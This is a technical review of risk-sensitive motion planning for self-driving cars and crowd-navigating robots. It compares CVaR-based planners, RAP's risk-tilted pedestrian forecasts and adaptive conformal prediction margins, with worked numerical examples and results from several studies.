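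RACP recovered more than half of the progress lost under full caution and still avoided collisions. It did so by deciding to brake later, so it braked harder and stopped closer to the other vehicles.

Mustafa and colleagues set the shared stretch at 2.4 seconds, assuming that the other drivers' intentions would be fairly clear by then. When they shortened it to 2 seconds or less, the planner could not always stay within the risk limit. All the road users in these tests were vehicles. Pedestrians may be harder to plan for in this way, since someone who slows down halfway across the road gives no sign of it beforehand.

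### Risk measures in planners of 2026

Newer systems apply the same idea to much larger learned planners. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) starts from DrivoR, an end-to-end network that turns camera images into 64 candidate paths and picks one. It keeps DrivoR's perception and candidate generator and replaces only the scoring. The new scorer generates four possible futures for each candidate and estimates the range of outcomes. It then ranks the candidates by average outcome, with deductions if the worst 20% of outcomes are bad or if results vary between futures.

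On NAVSIM-v1, a test that replays short recorded scenes, the system's overall score rose from 93.1 to 94.2 out of 100, though its progress score fell slightly, from 89.1 to 88.7. The overall score also rose from 48.3 to 51.3 on a harder set of scenes from NAVSIM-v2, and from 35.7 to 39.5 on HUGSIM, a closed-loop test in reconstructed streets.

Zhao and colleagues added the parts of the scorer one at a time, and most of the gain came from parts other than the risk measure. Risk-sensitive ranking, added last, raised the NAVSIM-v1 score by 0.3 points and the NAVSIM-v2 score by 0.7. Predicting the consequences of each candidate in more detail contributed more.

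RCSP suggests something similar. It keeps a short list of ways an obstacle might move, including slow, fast, yielding and aggressive motion, and gives more weight to those that fit recent observations. It then scores the robot's options by CVaR and passes the chosen one through a separate safety filter. In 60 simulated runs through narrow passages with moving obstacles, it reached the goal every time without a collision. When CVaR was replaced with average risk, the robot collided once. When the filter was removed instead, it collided in 47% of runs and reached the goal in 18%.

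The list of motions matters for pedestrians who differ from the training data because a planner can account only for dangers that appear in its forecasts, and Han and Zhu added slow and fast movers to those forecasts by hand. But their planner took about half a second per decision, five times as long as the 2020 crowd robot's whole cycle. On DynaBARN, a public test of robot navigation, Han and Zhu's planner succeeded in 80% of runs, while two established planners without any risk measure succeeded in 97% and 93%.

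CVaR made a much bigger difference in Chang and Ahmed's *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026). A *barrier function* is a number that is positive while a vehicle is safe and negative when it isn't. Theirs is a conservative estimate of the gap between the car and everyone around it. They computed this gap for paths proposed by PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, in 300 recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They used half of the drives to measure how far the predicted gap exceeded the real one, which gave them a correction to subtract from future predictions. They wanted the real gap to match or exceed the corrected prediction at least 90% of the time.

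The correction had to be 1.43 m with a single forecast but was 0.03 m with CVaR over sampled forecasts, because the predicted gap already allowed for bad outcomes. With CVaR, the method could certify 87.3% of chosen paths as free of contact, up from 68.7%. Wrong certificates also rose from 0.7% to 2% of test drives, a difference of only two drives.

The correction varied less between cities with CVaR than with a single forecast. With a single forecast, it ranged from 0.15 m in Pittsburgh to 2.70 m in Singapore, so a value measured in Pittsburgh would have been far too small in Singapore. With CVaR, it stayed between 0.02 m and 0.24 m. Each figure is based on only 50 drives, and the formal guarantee still requires new drives to resemble those used for calibration.

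Better certificates did not clearly produce safer driving. In 50 closed-loop scenarios, a simplified version without the calibrated correction overrode PDM-Closed's choice whenever the predicted gap was negative and a better option existed. In one scene, at the moment Chang and Ahmed illustrate, it widened the gap to a pedestrian from 0.73 m to 1.12 m. Across all the scenarios, however, collisions were unchanged and the smallest gap grew by less than 2 cm on average.

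The table sets the contribution of the risk measure apart from everything else that these systems changed.

| System | Measure | Without a tail measure | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | NAVSIM-v1 score | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | NAVSIM-v2 score, hard scenes | 50.6 | 51.3 |
| Han and Zhu | Runs without a collision | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Chang and Ahmed | Correction to the predicted gap | 1.43 m | 0.03 m |

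### What the planner is well placed to do

The danger depends on the car's path as much as on the pedestrian, and the planner has the exact path it is evaluating. In the earlier crossing example, a person walking at 1.125 m/s is in the way of a car that arrives after 3 seconds. If the car brakes and arrives after 5 seconds, the same person is out of the way. If it speeds up and arrives after 2 seconds, it hits both the slow walker and the brisk one. A planner that computes risk separately for each candidate path accounts for these differences without a rule about which walking speeds are dangerous.

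Keeping caution out of the forecasts also lets developers check them against what pedestrians do. If a predictor gives a 10% chance of dawdling in each of 1,000 similar situations, about 100 pedestrians should dawdle. If 300 do, behaviour has probably shifted, and the developers know which situations to investigate. Deliberately pessimistic forecasts would make that comparison harder to interpret. RiSE-Drive loses some of this advantage because its four futures are codes inside a network, not paths that developers can compare with a pedestrian's track.

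Finally, an operator can change the risk level without retraining anything, perhaps to drive more carefully near a school. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice with a network that learns to raise and lower the risk level as a robot moves through a crowd. Adjustability alone doesn't favor putting caution in the planner over the predictor, though, because the predictor in *RAP* also takes the risk level as an input.

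### Does the planner have to be rewritten?

In *RAP*, Nishimura and colleagues object that making an existing planner sensitive to risk often requires "non-trivial modifications" to its optimisation algorithm. A company may already have a complex planner that it can't easily change.

The objection is weak for planners that sample candidates and score them, because they already have a table of costs and only the step that averages each row has to change. *RAP* uses a planner of this kind in its experiments. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) extends the reply to planners that reason about things they can't observe, such as a pedestrian's intentions, by applying CVaR to the cost of each time step and leaving the search algorithm unchanged. Applying CVaR this way can understate the risk of a whole path when costs at different time steps are strongly linked,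 as they may be when a slow walker stays slow all the way across.

The objection is stronger against planners that follow gradients. Nishimura and colleagues had to derive a new gradient for entropic risk in 2020, though their algorithm kept the same structure. The objection also applies to planners that use one forecast per person, as PDM-Closed does, because one forecast has no tail to average. Such a planner needs a new source of samples and has to score every candidate plan against all of them. The averaging step takes a few lines of code, but drawing and scoring enough samples several times a second can take more computing power than the vehicle can spare.

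## The case for putting caution in the predictor

A planner that can process only a few forecast samples may miss a rare danger. Nishimura and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who has a 95% chance of turning right and a 5% chance of crossing in front of the car. With ten samples from an accurate predictor, there is a 60% chance that none of them includes the crossing, and CVaR can't give weight to an outcome that isn't among the samples. It takes 59 samples to bring that chance below 5%.

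If the predictor instead included the crossing in half of its samples, ten samples would almost always contain it, and a planner that averaged the costs would slow down. RAP uses this idea, biasing the forecasts towards costly outcomes. The amount of bias is hard to choose, since a predictor that always forecast the worst case would make the car stop for every pedestrian at the kerb. RAP sets the amount by requiring the average cost of the biased forecasts to equal the CVaR of the original ones, so a risk-neutral planner that averages over the biased forecasts gets the same score as a CVaR planner using the originals.

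### The base predictor

RAP starts from a *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE), a type of neural network that can generate many different outputs for the same input. During training, an *encoder* compresses a pedestrian's past path and the path they then walked into a short list of numbers called a *latent vector*. A *decoder* learns to reconstruct the future path from the past path and the latent vector. Because the decoder already has the past path, the latent vector comes to hold what that path doesn't determine, such as whether the person speeds up.

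The encoder outputs the centre and spread of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and during training the system draws the latent vector from it. Training also pulls this distribution towards a *prior*, a distribution over latent vectors that doesn't depend on the future path. When the system is in use, the future path is unknown, so it draws latent vectors from the prior and decodes each one into a forecast sample.

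### The second encoder

Once the base model works, the developers freeze its decoder and train a second encoder. This encoder takes the pedestrian's past path, the risk level σ and the vehicle's plan, and outputs a new distribution over latent vectors. Because the decoder hasn't changed, the tilted forecasts are still paths that the base model could have produced, only in different proportions.

Let x be the past path, a the vehicle's plan, z a latent vector, g(x, z) the path that the decoder makes from it, and J the cost of the plan if the pedestrian follows that path. With p for the prior and q for the second encoder's distribution, the training problem is

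$$\min_{q}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[J(a,g(x,z))\big]=\mathrm{CVaR}_{\sigma,\;z\sim p}\big[J(a,g(x,z))\big]$$

The *KL divergence*, KL(q‖p), is the average of log(q/p) over samples from q. It is zero when q and p are identical and grows as q puts more weight on futures that are unlikely under p. Many distributions satisfy the constraint, and minimising the KL divergence selects the one that departs least from the original forecasts.

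For a car that keeps its speed, the ten invented forecasts from the earlier example give a CVaR of 5 at σ = 0.8. The table compares two ways to raise the average cost to 5.

| What the pedestrian does | Cost | Original forecasts | Only the worst fifth | Smallest change in KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets clear | 0 | 80% | 0% | 31.6% |
| Dawdles a little | 2 | 10% | 50% | 7.8% |
| Dawdles badly | 8 | 10% | 50% | 60.5% |
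| Average cost | – | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| KL divergence from the original | – | 0 | 1.61 | 0.78 |

Drawing only from the worst fifth gives the right average but leaves out the future in which the pedestrian gets clear. The solution with the smallest KL divergence keeps all three futures and makes the bad one six times as likely. It multiplies each probability by e^{λJ}, with λ about 0.34 here, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Entropic risk weights costs exponentially in the same way. When RAP's second encoder outputs a Gaussian, it can only approximate the smallest-KL solution, which is usually not Gaussian.

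### The training loop

Algorithm 1 in *RAP* trains the second encoder by repeating a short cycle:

1. Take a pedestrian's past path, a plan for the vehicle and a risk level.
2. Draw many latent vectors from the prior, decode them, compute the plan's cost for each resulting path, and estimate the CVaR of those costs. This is the target.
3. Draw a separate set of latent vectors from the second encoder, decode them and average the costs.
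4. Compute a loss, which is a penalty for the gap between that average and the target plus a weighted KL divergence.
5. Adjust the second encoder to reduce the loss, leaving the decoder alone.

Step 2 takes the most computation. Nishimura and colleagues warn in their software's instructions that drawing more samples in this step makes the risk estimate more accurate but can make training very slow, and that the step may exhaust a graphics card's memory. This step uses the cost function but not the planner, so engineers have to choose a cost function before it begins.

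The penalty in step 4 treats overestimates and underestimates of risk differently. The formula printed in *RAP* appears to contain a mistake. Where its two branches meet, the penalty drops from 1 to 0 as the scaled gap grows, so a slightly larger error would count for less. Adding 1 to the second branch would remove the jump. The mistake probably has little practical effect, because training follows the slope of the loss, which a constant doesn't change. The project's web page *didactic setting* describes the penalty as a plain squared difference, which is continuous but symmetric. Anyone reproducing the method would do better to copy the penalty from the released software than from either description.

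### The same model, tilted both ways

The earlier crossing example showed that slow walkers are dangerous in some scenes and fast walkers in others. A simulation described in *didactic setting* tests whether RAP can tell these scenes apart. A car drives at constant speed along a straight road, and one pedestrian walks in a straight line. The distribution of distances the pedestrian covers in 4.5 seconds has two peaks, one for slow walking and one for fast. Simulated sensor noise keeps the predictor from estimating the pedestrian's speed accurately.

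In one scene, the car passes safely in front of a slow walker but would hit a fast one. At σ = 1, the forecasts are faster on average than both the pedestrian's true behaviour and the forecasts at σ = 0. In the other scene, the pedestrian starts a few metres further across, so a fast walker gets clear of the car but a slow one doesn't. The forecasts at σ = 1 are now slower than average. The model was given no rule about speed and learned from the cost alone whether to make its forecasts faster or slower.

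In both scenes, the less dangerous way of walking nearly disappears from the forecasts at σ = 1. The forecasts at σ = 0 include both ways, though they blur the two peaks together slightly.

### What the proofs cover

Nishimura and colleagues first prove that the constraint can always be met, using a distribution that puts all of the probability on a single future whose cost equals the CVaR. That distribution is useless as a forecast, and its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite. The proof therefore doesn't show that a sensible set of forecasts can meet the constraint.

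The system could instead draw only from the worst 1 − σ share of the original futures, whose average cost is the CVaR by definition. For a continuous distribution, the KL divergence from the original forecasts would be log(1/(1 − σ)), or about 3.0 at σ = 0.95. A solution at a finite distance from the original forecasts therefore exists at any risk level below 1, and the best solution is at least as close.

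The second result is that only one probability distribution over paths meets the constraint with the smallest KL divergence. However, RAP minimises the divergence between distributions over latent vectors, and the uniqueness proof extends to these only if the decoder preserves volume, that is, doesn't stretch or squeeze any region as it turns latent vectors into paths. Ordinary neural networks don't generally preserve volume, so the theorem doesn't cover the decoders that people use. For example, two latent vectors that are far apart might decode to almost the same path. Moving probability from one to the other would then add to the measured divergence while barely changing the forecasts.

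Neither proof guarantees that training finds the solution. Only experiments can settle that.

### Results on recorded traffic

Nishimura and colleagues also trained RAP on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. They measured the *risk error*, the difference between the average cost of the tilted forecasts and the CVaR of the original ones. This error stayed near zero up to a risk level (σ) of 0.95, but at σ = 1 the tilted forecasts underestimated the risk.

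The failure at σ = 1 is to be expected, because the target there is the worst possible cost, and an average can equal the worst case only if every forecast is a worst case. Suppose that the latent vector were a single number with a standard Gaussian prior, and that cost rose in proportion to it. The second encoder would have to move the centre of the distribution by 1.4 standard deviations at σ = 0.8, by 2.1 at 0.95 and by 2.7 at 0.99. At σ = 1, no finite shift would be enough. An operator who chose the setting labelled "worst case" would therefore get something milder than the worst case.

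The forecasts also became less accurate as the risk level rose, with larger errors in final position. This follows from the design, because the tilted forecasts show road users behaving dangerously and most recorded road users did not. Researchers therefore can't use the usual accuracy scores to tell a well-tilted predictor from a bad one.

A small risk error shows only that the second encoder reproduces the base model's estimate of the tail, which may be wrong. Like CVaR in the planner, RAP does not account for slow walkers if the base model's predictions omit them.

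### When the model assumes the wrong plan

In the Waymo experiments, the second encoder didn't receive the vehicle's plan and had to infer one from the scene. Nishimura and colleagues show a case in which it inferred the wrong plan, so the forecasts were biased towards a collision on a path the car wasn't taking. Such forecasts neither describe what the other road user will probably do nor show the danger the car faces.

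Supplying the plan fixes this for that plan, but a planner compares many. In the ten-forecast example, the tilted probabilities were computed for a car that keeps its speed. If the planner uses them to score easing off, which has a cost of 1 when the pedestrian dawdles badly, the average cost is 0.6, slightly above the correct CVaR of 0.5. The error is much worse for a plan that is dangerous only if the pedestrian gets clear quickly, such as steering round behind someone who was expected to dawdle. The tilted forecasts make that plan look safer than it is, because they lower the probability of the pedestrian getting clear quickly from 80% to 32%.

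A planner could avoid this by requesting new forecasts for each candidate. With 1,000 candidates per decision, though, it would have to run the second encoder and the decoder 1,000 times for each pedestrian. A conventional CVaR planner generates its forecasts once and reuses them for every candidate, so it does many more cost calculations but runs a neural network far fewer times. RAP saves computation most clearly when the planner can use one set of tilted forecasts for several fairly similar candidates.

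### What the developers gain, and what training costs

A company that already has a risk-neutral planner can keep it, which matters most when the planner is hard to modify.

The other benefit is that the heavy sampling happens during training, so the vehicle needs only enough samples to estimate an average, which usually takes far fewer than estimating a tail. Nishimura and colleagues tested this in planning experiments with one simulated pedestrian.

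Training the base model took 6 hours and 20 minutes. Training the second encoder took another 4 days and 10 hours, about 17 times as long. For a company that already runs large training jobs, four more days is a minor burden if it saves computation on every vehicle in a fleet. But the company has to repeat that training whenever engineers change the weights in the cost function, for example to penalize passing close to a pedestrian more heavily. A planner that computes CVaR itself can use the new cost function immediately.

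Nishimura and colleagues released their software but not the model they trained on Waymo data, because the dataset's licence forbids sharing it. Anyone who wants to check the results on real traffic therefore has to repeat the training.

### Objections to tilted forecasts

The main objection is that the forecasts no longer describe reality. This makes them harder to check and can mislead other software that uses them. For instance, a module that decides when to sound the horn would sound it far too often if it treated a 60% chance of dawdling as the true probability. The reply is that the original predictor still exists. At σ = 0 the target is the ordinary average, so the smallest change is no change, and the second encoder should reproduce the original forecasts. A vehicle could record both sets and let developers check the untilted one. This reply is fairly good, provided that everyone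 using the forecasts knows which set they have.

The objection that the forecasts depend on a single cost function is harder to answer. Engineers often want to weigh several dangers separately, such as hitting a pedestrian and being hit from behind after braking hard. A pedestrian forecast that is pessimistic about hitting the pedestrian may be optimistic about being hit from behind. Using CVaR in the planner avoids this problem, because the planner can apply any number of cost functions to the same neutral forecasts.

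RAP also tilts each road user's forecast toward dangerous outcomes separately. The network can account for how nearby people have been moving, but it doesn't select their dangerous futures jointly. Suppose two strangers each have a 5% chance of stepping out. If they decide independently, both will step out about once in 400 times, but a predictor that tilts each forecast separately could predict this far too often. The car would then be more cautious than the chosen risk level implies. The predictor can make the opposite error with a couple walking together, because if one crosses, the other usually does too. A joint forecast for everyone would handle both cases, but it would be harder to train because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of people.

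### Earlier predictors built around the planner

Researchers had linked predictors to planners before RAP, mostly to make forecasts more accurate where accuracy matters. *PiP* (2020) fed the vehicle's planned path into the predictor, so the forecasts for surrounding traffic changed with the plan. It credits Rhinehart with what was probably the first such attempt, which used the vehicle's goal. Conditioning on a plan captures how other people respond to the car, but it doesn't make the forecasts more cautious.

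Four of RAP's five authors had worked on a more closely related method, described in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues, 2022). The paper gives the example of two pedestrians, one in front of the car and one behind it. Ordinary training penalises errors about both equally, although only the person in front is likely to affect how the car should drive. The method gives more weight in training to people who are likely to affect the car's driving.

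One version sets each person's weight by replacing their real path in a recorded scene with one sampled from the predictor, then rerunning the vehicle's controller. The weight is high if the steering and acceleration change a lot for even one of several sampled paths, and low if they barely change. Another version trains a network to imitate the vehicle's driving and uses the attention it gives each person as the weight. Both treat the controller as a black box, so it can contain rules that have no gradient. McAllister and colleagues report that these weights improved driving in the CARLA simulator.

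These forecasts are still meant to describe what people will do, so the main objection to RAP doesn't apply to them, but they also lack its main advantage. Even a perfectly accurate predictor would show the cyclist turning right in 19 samples out of 20, and a planner with few samples would miss the crossing.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) calls task-aware prediction underexplored and criticises earlier work for testing it without letting the vehicle act on the forecasts. This criticism is reasonable for methods scored only on recordings, but it doesn't apply to McAllister and colleagues, who tested driving in a simulator. *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control* (2022) notes that researchers had designed attacks that worsen a control system's performance but hadn't used them to build a system that makes better decisions.

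### What came after RAP

The closest later work, *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning* (Kedia, Dan and Choudhury, 2023), replaces RAP's risk level by training a predictor and a planner against each other. The predictor learns to forecast futures in which the planner's path scores worse than the path a human demonstrator took in the same situation, and the planner learns to reduce that difference. The predictor's loss also includes a term that rewards giving high probability to what people really did, which keeps the forecasts realistic.

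Comparing the planner with the demonstrator limits the predictor's pessimism. Suppose drivers leave extra room for a cyclist. A forecast in which the cyclist swerves has a high cost for a planner that passes close by but a low cost for the demonstrator, so the predictor learns to produce it. A forecast in which the cyclist turns and rides straight at the car has about the same cost for both, so training doesn't reward the predictor for it. RAP doesn't make this comparison, so its caution depends entirely on the cost function and the chosen σ.

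Kedia and colleagues tested their system in a simulator in which five people ignore the robot, using half of 5,000 recorded runs for training and the rest for testing. They also used recordings of real pedestrians from five datasets, training on four and testing on the fifth. They report safer plans in both tests. However, the planner has to be trained along with the predictor, so a company can't keep the planner it already has, and an operator has no setting for increasing caution near a school. Their version for real pedestrians made only one forecast per person, which is simple for the planner to use but can't show that the person might either wait or cross.

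*Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses an adjustable risk level similar to RAP's. Its network makes several forecasts for each vehicle, each guided by a preset level of risk. Higher levels gave more aggressive paths that collided more often, and in one scene the forecast vehicle sped up slightly, as if to cause a crash. Low-risk forecasts kept well away from danger. The network serves a different purpose from RAP, because it spreads its forecasts over a range of risks so that one will be close to the truth in a near-crash. It doesn't match their average cost to a risk measure, as RAP does.

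The phrase "risk-aware prediction" can mislead here, because many researchers use it for a predictor that is more accurate in dangerous places. In *Risk-aware Trajectory Prediction by Incorporating Spatio-temporal Traffic Interaction Analysis*, Thuremella, Ince and Kunze (2024) divided maps of Boston and Singapore neighbourhoods into grids and counted how often each square held the closest encounter between a moving vehicle and a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. They then gave training examples from the riskiest squares up to ten times as much weight. For pedestrians in high-risk places, the error in final position after four seconds fell by 3%, from 0.856 m to 0.829 m. They had expected little change for pedestrians, reasoning that people cross at a steady pace wherever they are. RAP's position error, by contrast, grows as the risk level rises.

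*From Cues to Horizons* (2026) finds that predictors in this wider family often treat risk as an extra signal attached to the past path, without modelling how the risk develops or how uncertain it is. This criticism applies less to RAP, which computes its costs on future paths and considers their whole distribution.

Like RAP, *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) addresses limited computing power, but it does not tilt its forecasts toward dangerous outcomes. It first makes a quick estimate of the collision risk from each moving obstacle, then sends the dangerous ones to a slow, accurate predictor and the rest to a faster, less accurate one. The planner keeps a wider margin where the forecasts are less reliable. In simulation, this gave a better balance between avoiding collisions and reaching the goal quickly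 than using a single predictor for every obstacle. The weak point is the first estimate, since a pedestrian wrongly rated as harmless gets the less accurate forecast.

Two systems from late 2026 deal with the problem that RAP ran into on the Waymo data. *CorrRisk-WM* (Guo and Langari, 2026) forecasts the movement of everyone in the scene. Then, for each path the car might take, it estimates when someone might first enter the strip of road the car would sweep and how likely a near miss is. The paths share one model of the surroundings, so the system doesn't need new forecasts for each. On 29,176 recorded Waymo scenarios, the paths it chose collided in 4.88% of cases, the lowest rate among the methods compared. The other road users in the recordings couldn't react to the car, so the rate in real traffic may differ.

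*FIRE-Drive* (2026) does something similar inside an end-to-end network. The network builds a map of possible hazards around the car and, before scoring each candidate path, uses the parts of the map that the path passes through. It can therefore learn how much a given hazard should affect the score, instead of subtracting a fixed penalty afterwards.

Both systems return the assessment of risk to the step where the vehicle compares its options, although a trained network now does much of what a CVaR planner would do by sampling. No later system appears to have adopted RAP's exact rule of matching the average cost of tilted forecasts to the CVaR of the originals. One reason may be that the rule requires the vehicle's plan before a forecast can be made. Another may be the spread of networks that predict and plan together, since a company that uses one has no separate, risk-neutral planner to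 preserve.

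## Correcting the forecasts while driving

Developers choose the level of caution in advance, whether they build it into the planner or the predictor, and no level can make up for a pedestrian movement that the forecasts leave out. During driving, however, the sensors soon show where the pedestrian actually went, so the system can measure how far off its forecast was. If recent forecasts have missed by half a metre, the planner can leave more room, and if they have been accurate, it can leave less. Developers then don't have to guess beforehand how behaviour will change, but this relies on the next few errors resembling the last few.

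### A margin that grows with each miss

The usual tool is *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that puts a safety distance, here called a *conformal margin*, around each forecast. In the basic version, developers measure forecast errors on recordings that the predictor did not train on, then choose a margin large enough to contain, say, 90% of those errors. New pedestrians will also stay within the margin about 90% of the time, but only if they behave like the recorded ones. A test-time shift breaks that condition, which Chang and Ahmed's correction to the predicted gap also requires.

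Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped this condition by adjusting the method after every observation. Their version takes each margin from a list of past errors and moves further up the list after a miss. After a long run of misses, the margin can become infinite, which would leave a car with no acceptable path. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, avoid this by adjusting the margin directly:

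$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\gamma\,(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha)$$

Here q is the margin, α is the target miss rate and γ is the step size. The term err is 1 if the pedestrian's true position fell outside the margin and 0 if it fell inside.

Suppose the margin is 0.3 m, the target miss rate is 10%, the step size is 0.1, and the forecasts suddenly become wrong by 0.8 m every time. Each miss adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09 m to the margin. After five misses the margin is 0.75 m, which is still too small, and after six it is 0.84 m. With an update every 0.25 seconds, six updates take 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) travels 21 m.

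From then on, each forecast that falls within the margin reduces it by 0.01 m. When the margin has shrunk to 0.79 m, one forecast falls outside it, and the margin jumps to 0.88 m and starts shrinking again. As intended, one forecast in ten ends up outside the margin. If the pedestrians went back to their old behaviour, the car would stay cautious for longer than necessary, because the margin would take 54 updates, or 13.5 seconds, to return to 0.3 m.

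A larger step size shortens the wait:

| Step size | Added per miss | Misses before the margin covers 0.8 m | Time | Distance at 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 m | 12 | 3 s | 42 m |
| 0.1 | 0.09 m | 6 | 1.5 s | 21 m |
| 0.2 | 0.18 m | 3 | 0.75 s | 10.5 m |

The drawback of a large step size is that the margin fluctuates even when pedestrians' behaviour is stable. Developers who don't know how large a shift to expect can use the method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), which runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have recently tracked the errors best.

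The margin doesn't always have to cover the whole error. In the earlier crossing example, the forecast put the pedestrian 0.3 m clear of the car's path, but the pedestrian was walking slowly and was actually 1.1 m behind that position. Any margin above 0.3 m would have overlapped the car's path and given the planner a reason to brake, but it would also have made the car brake for every brisk walker.

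### Late feedback

The worked example assumes that the system can check each forecast at the next update, but planning requires forecasts several seconds ahead, which the system can't check until those seconds have passed. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that handles this delay while steering a drone away from a flying frisbee. The planner keeps a separate margin for each number of steps ahead, and updates the six-step margin, for example, using the forecast made six steps earlier. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) builds the same delay into its update rule.

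If the 0.8 m error is for forecasts two seconds ahead, the first forecast made after the change can't be checked until two seconds later. The sixth miss comes after 3.25 seconds, when the car has travelled about 45 m. Forecasts made just before the change would start to miss sooner, which might save about a second. In the crossing example, the car reached the pedestrian after three seconds.

The delay also weakens the theoretical guarantee. Dixit and colleagues prove that their margins reach the target rate on average for forecasts one step ahead. For longer forecasts, they assume that current errors are similar to those a few steps earlier, which is least likely just after pedestrians' behaviour has changed.

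### What the long-run guarantee covers

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their update reaches the target miss rate in the long run however the errors behave, as long as their size is limited. They also explain that the guarantee can't apply at every moment because, without assumptions about the data, that would require infinite margins.

The miss rate can take a long time to settle near its target. With a step size of 0.1 and errors of up to 2 m, the formula guarantees that the miss rate after T updates is within 21/T of the target. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target therefore takes 2,100 updates, or nearly nine minutes. A car might see one pedestrian for only ten seconds, or 40 updates, over which the formula allows a miss rate of up to 62%. That is the worst case, and the actual rate will usually be lower. But even if the miss rate averages 10%, all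 the misses could happen in the few seconds when someone steps in front of the car.

How quickly the margin helps depends on which pedestrians' forecast errors the system uses. If one person slows down in the middle of the road, the system has to learn from that person while they are crossing. If most people near a hospital walk slowly, the system could learn from the first few and have a suitable margin ready for the rest, but only if it pools errors across people. Both of the crowd-robot studies described below keep a separate margin for each person, so every newcomer starts with a default one.

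*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) pools forecast errors across everyone the robot is tracking. It squares each person's error, adds up the squares and takes the square root, then puts the same margin, adjusted to this combined error, around every person. The margin therefore grows with the size of the crowd. If the forecasts for nine people are each wrong by 0.3 m, the combined error is 0.9 m, three times what any one of them needs.

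A system can also use errors made elsewhere to correct its forecasts. When Angelopoulos and colleagues forecast COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, they added a model that learned from forecast errors in all 50 states. Over one ten-week period, the true figure fell outside the original forecast range eight times and outside the corrected range three times. A fleet of cars could share errors in a similar way, so that a car entering an unfamiliar district would start with margins that other cars had learned there.

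### When the margins leave no way through

A planner that must stay outside every margin may find no path once the margins grow. Guo and colleagues avoid this by separating the search for a path from the safety check. Their planner first treats the margins as penalties, so it always produces a path. It then checks that path against the full margins at every step. If the path fails, the planner checks a short list of simpler moves, such as holding position, slowing down and braking. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

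In the long run, the share of moments when the robot comes too close to someone is provably at most the target miss rate plus the share of moments when it had lost track of someone or had no certified action. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the margins are large, as they are likely to be after a shift in pedestrian behavior.

### Robots among rushing pedestrians

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests adaptive margins on a robot in a simulated crowd. Twenty people walk around a 12 m by 12 m square and ignore the robot, whose top speed is 1 m/s. The robot learns by trial and error to reach a goal. It receives forecasts of each person's movement for the next five time steps, each with its own margin, and uses the three step sizes in the table above. Training also limits how far the robot may intrude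 into the margins for the first two time steps.

After training, they tested the robot in three crowds that differed from the training crowd. In the first, 20% of the people could move at up to 2 m/s. In the second, everyone followed a different rule for avoiding each other. In the third, people walked in tight groups. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal in time without a collision. CrowdNav++ and SafeCrowdNav are earlier learned systems without these margins.

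| System | Familiar crowd | Rushing people | Different avoidance rule | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.09% | 69.71% | 91.28% | 75.73% |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.11% | 73.17% | 92.48% | 81.84% |
| Yao and colleagues, no margins | 92.67% | 74.19% | 95.68% | 71.07% |
| Yao and colleagues, margins as inputs only | 94.08% | 76.96% | 97.41% | 83.12% |
| Yao and colleagues, full method | 96.93% | 87.17% | 98.96% | 94.13% |

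When people rushed, the success rate fell by about 10 percentage points for the full method and 13 for CrowdNav++. The full method's lead grew from 11 points in the familiar crowd to 14, so most of its advantage existed before the shift. It collided in 12.75% of runs, up from 2.93%. It took longer to reach the goal than the other learned systems.

Giving the robot the margins as extra information hardly helped it cope with the rushing people. Success fell by 17 points with the information and by 18 without it. The robot became much more robust only when training also penalised it for entering the margins. Yao and colleagues didn't test the same penalty with fixed margins, so the benefit of adjusting the margins on the move is hard to separate from the benefit of teaching the robot to keep its distance.

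The choice of predictor mattered little. The results above use a neural network, but the full method did almost as well among rushing people, at 87.07%, with a predictor that keeps each person's current velocity constant.

Under the different avoidance rule, people turned less sharply and kept farther apart, which made the task easier, and every learned system did better than in the familiar crowd. The 98.96% success rate is therefore poor evidence that the method copes with new behaviour. The groups are a better test. With groups, the full method lost less than 3 points, while CrowdNav++'s results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

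The largest failure occurred when people did not make way for the robot as they had in training. Yao and colleagues trained another version of the full method among people who avoid the robot. It succeeded in 99.07% of runs in a similar crowd but only 50.48% among people who ignored the robot, and nearly all the failures were collisions. The robot had learned to rely on people stepping aside, and adaptive margins could not make up for that. The version trained among people who ignored the robot did well in both crowds.

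### People who speed up partway through

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) uses a similar simulation to test a change in people's speed during a run. Three-quarters of the people start at 0.8 times their normal speed and later switch to 1.8 times. In two further tests, 10 to 14 people either cross the robot's route from both sides at about 1.8 m/s or merge into a narrow stream in front of it.

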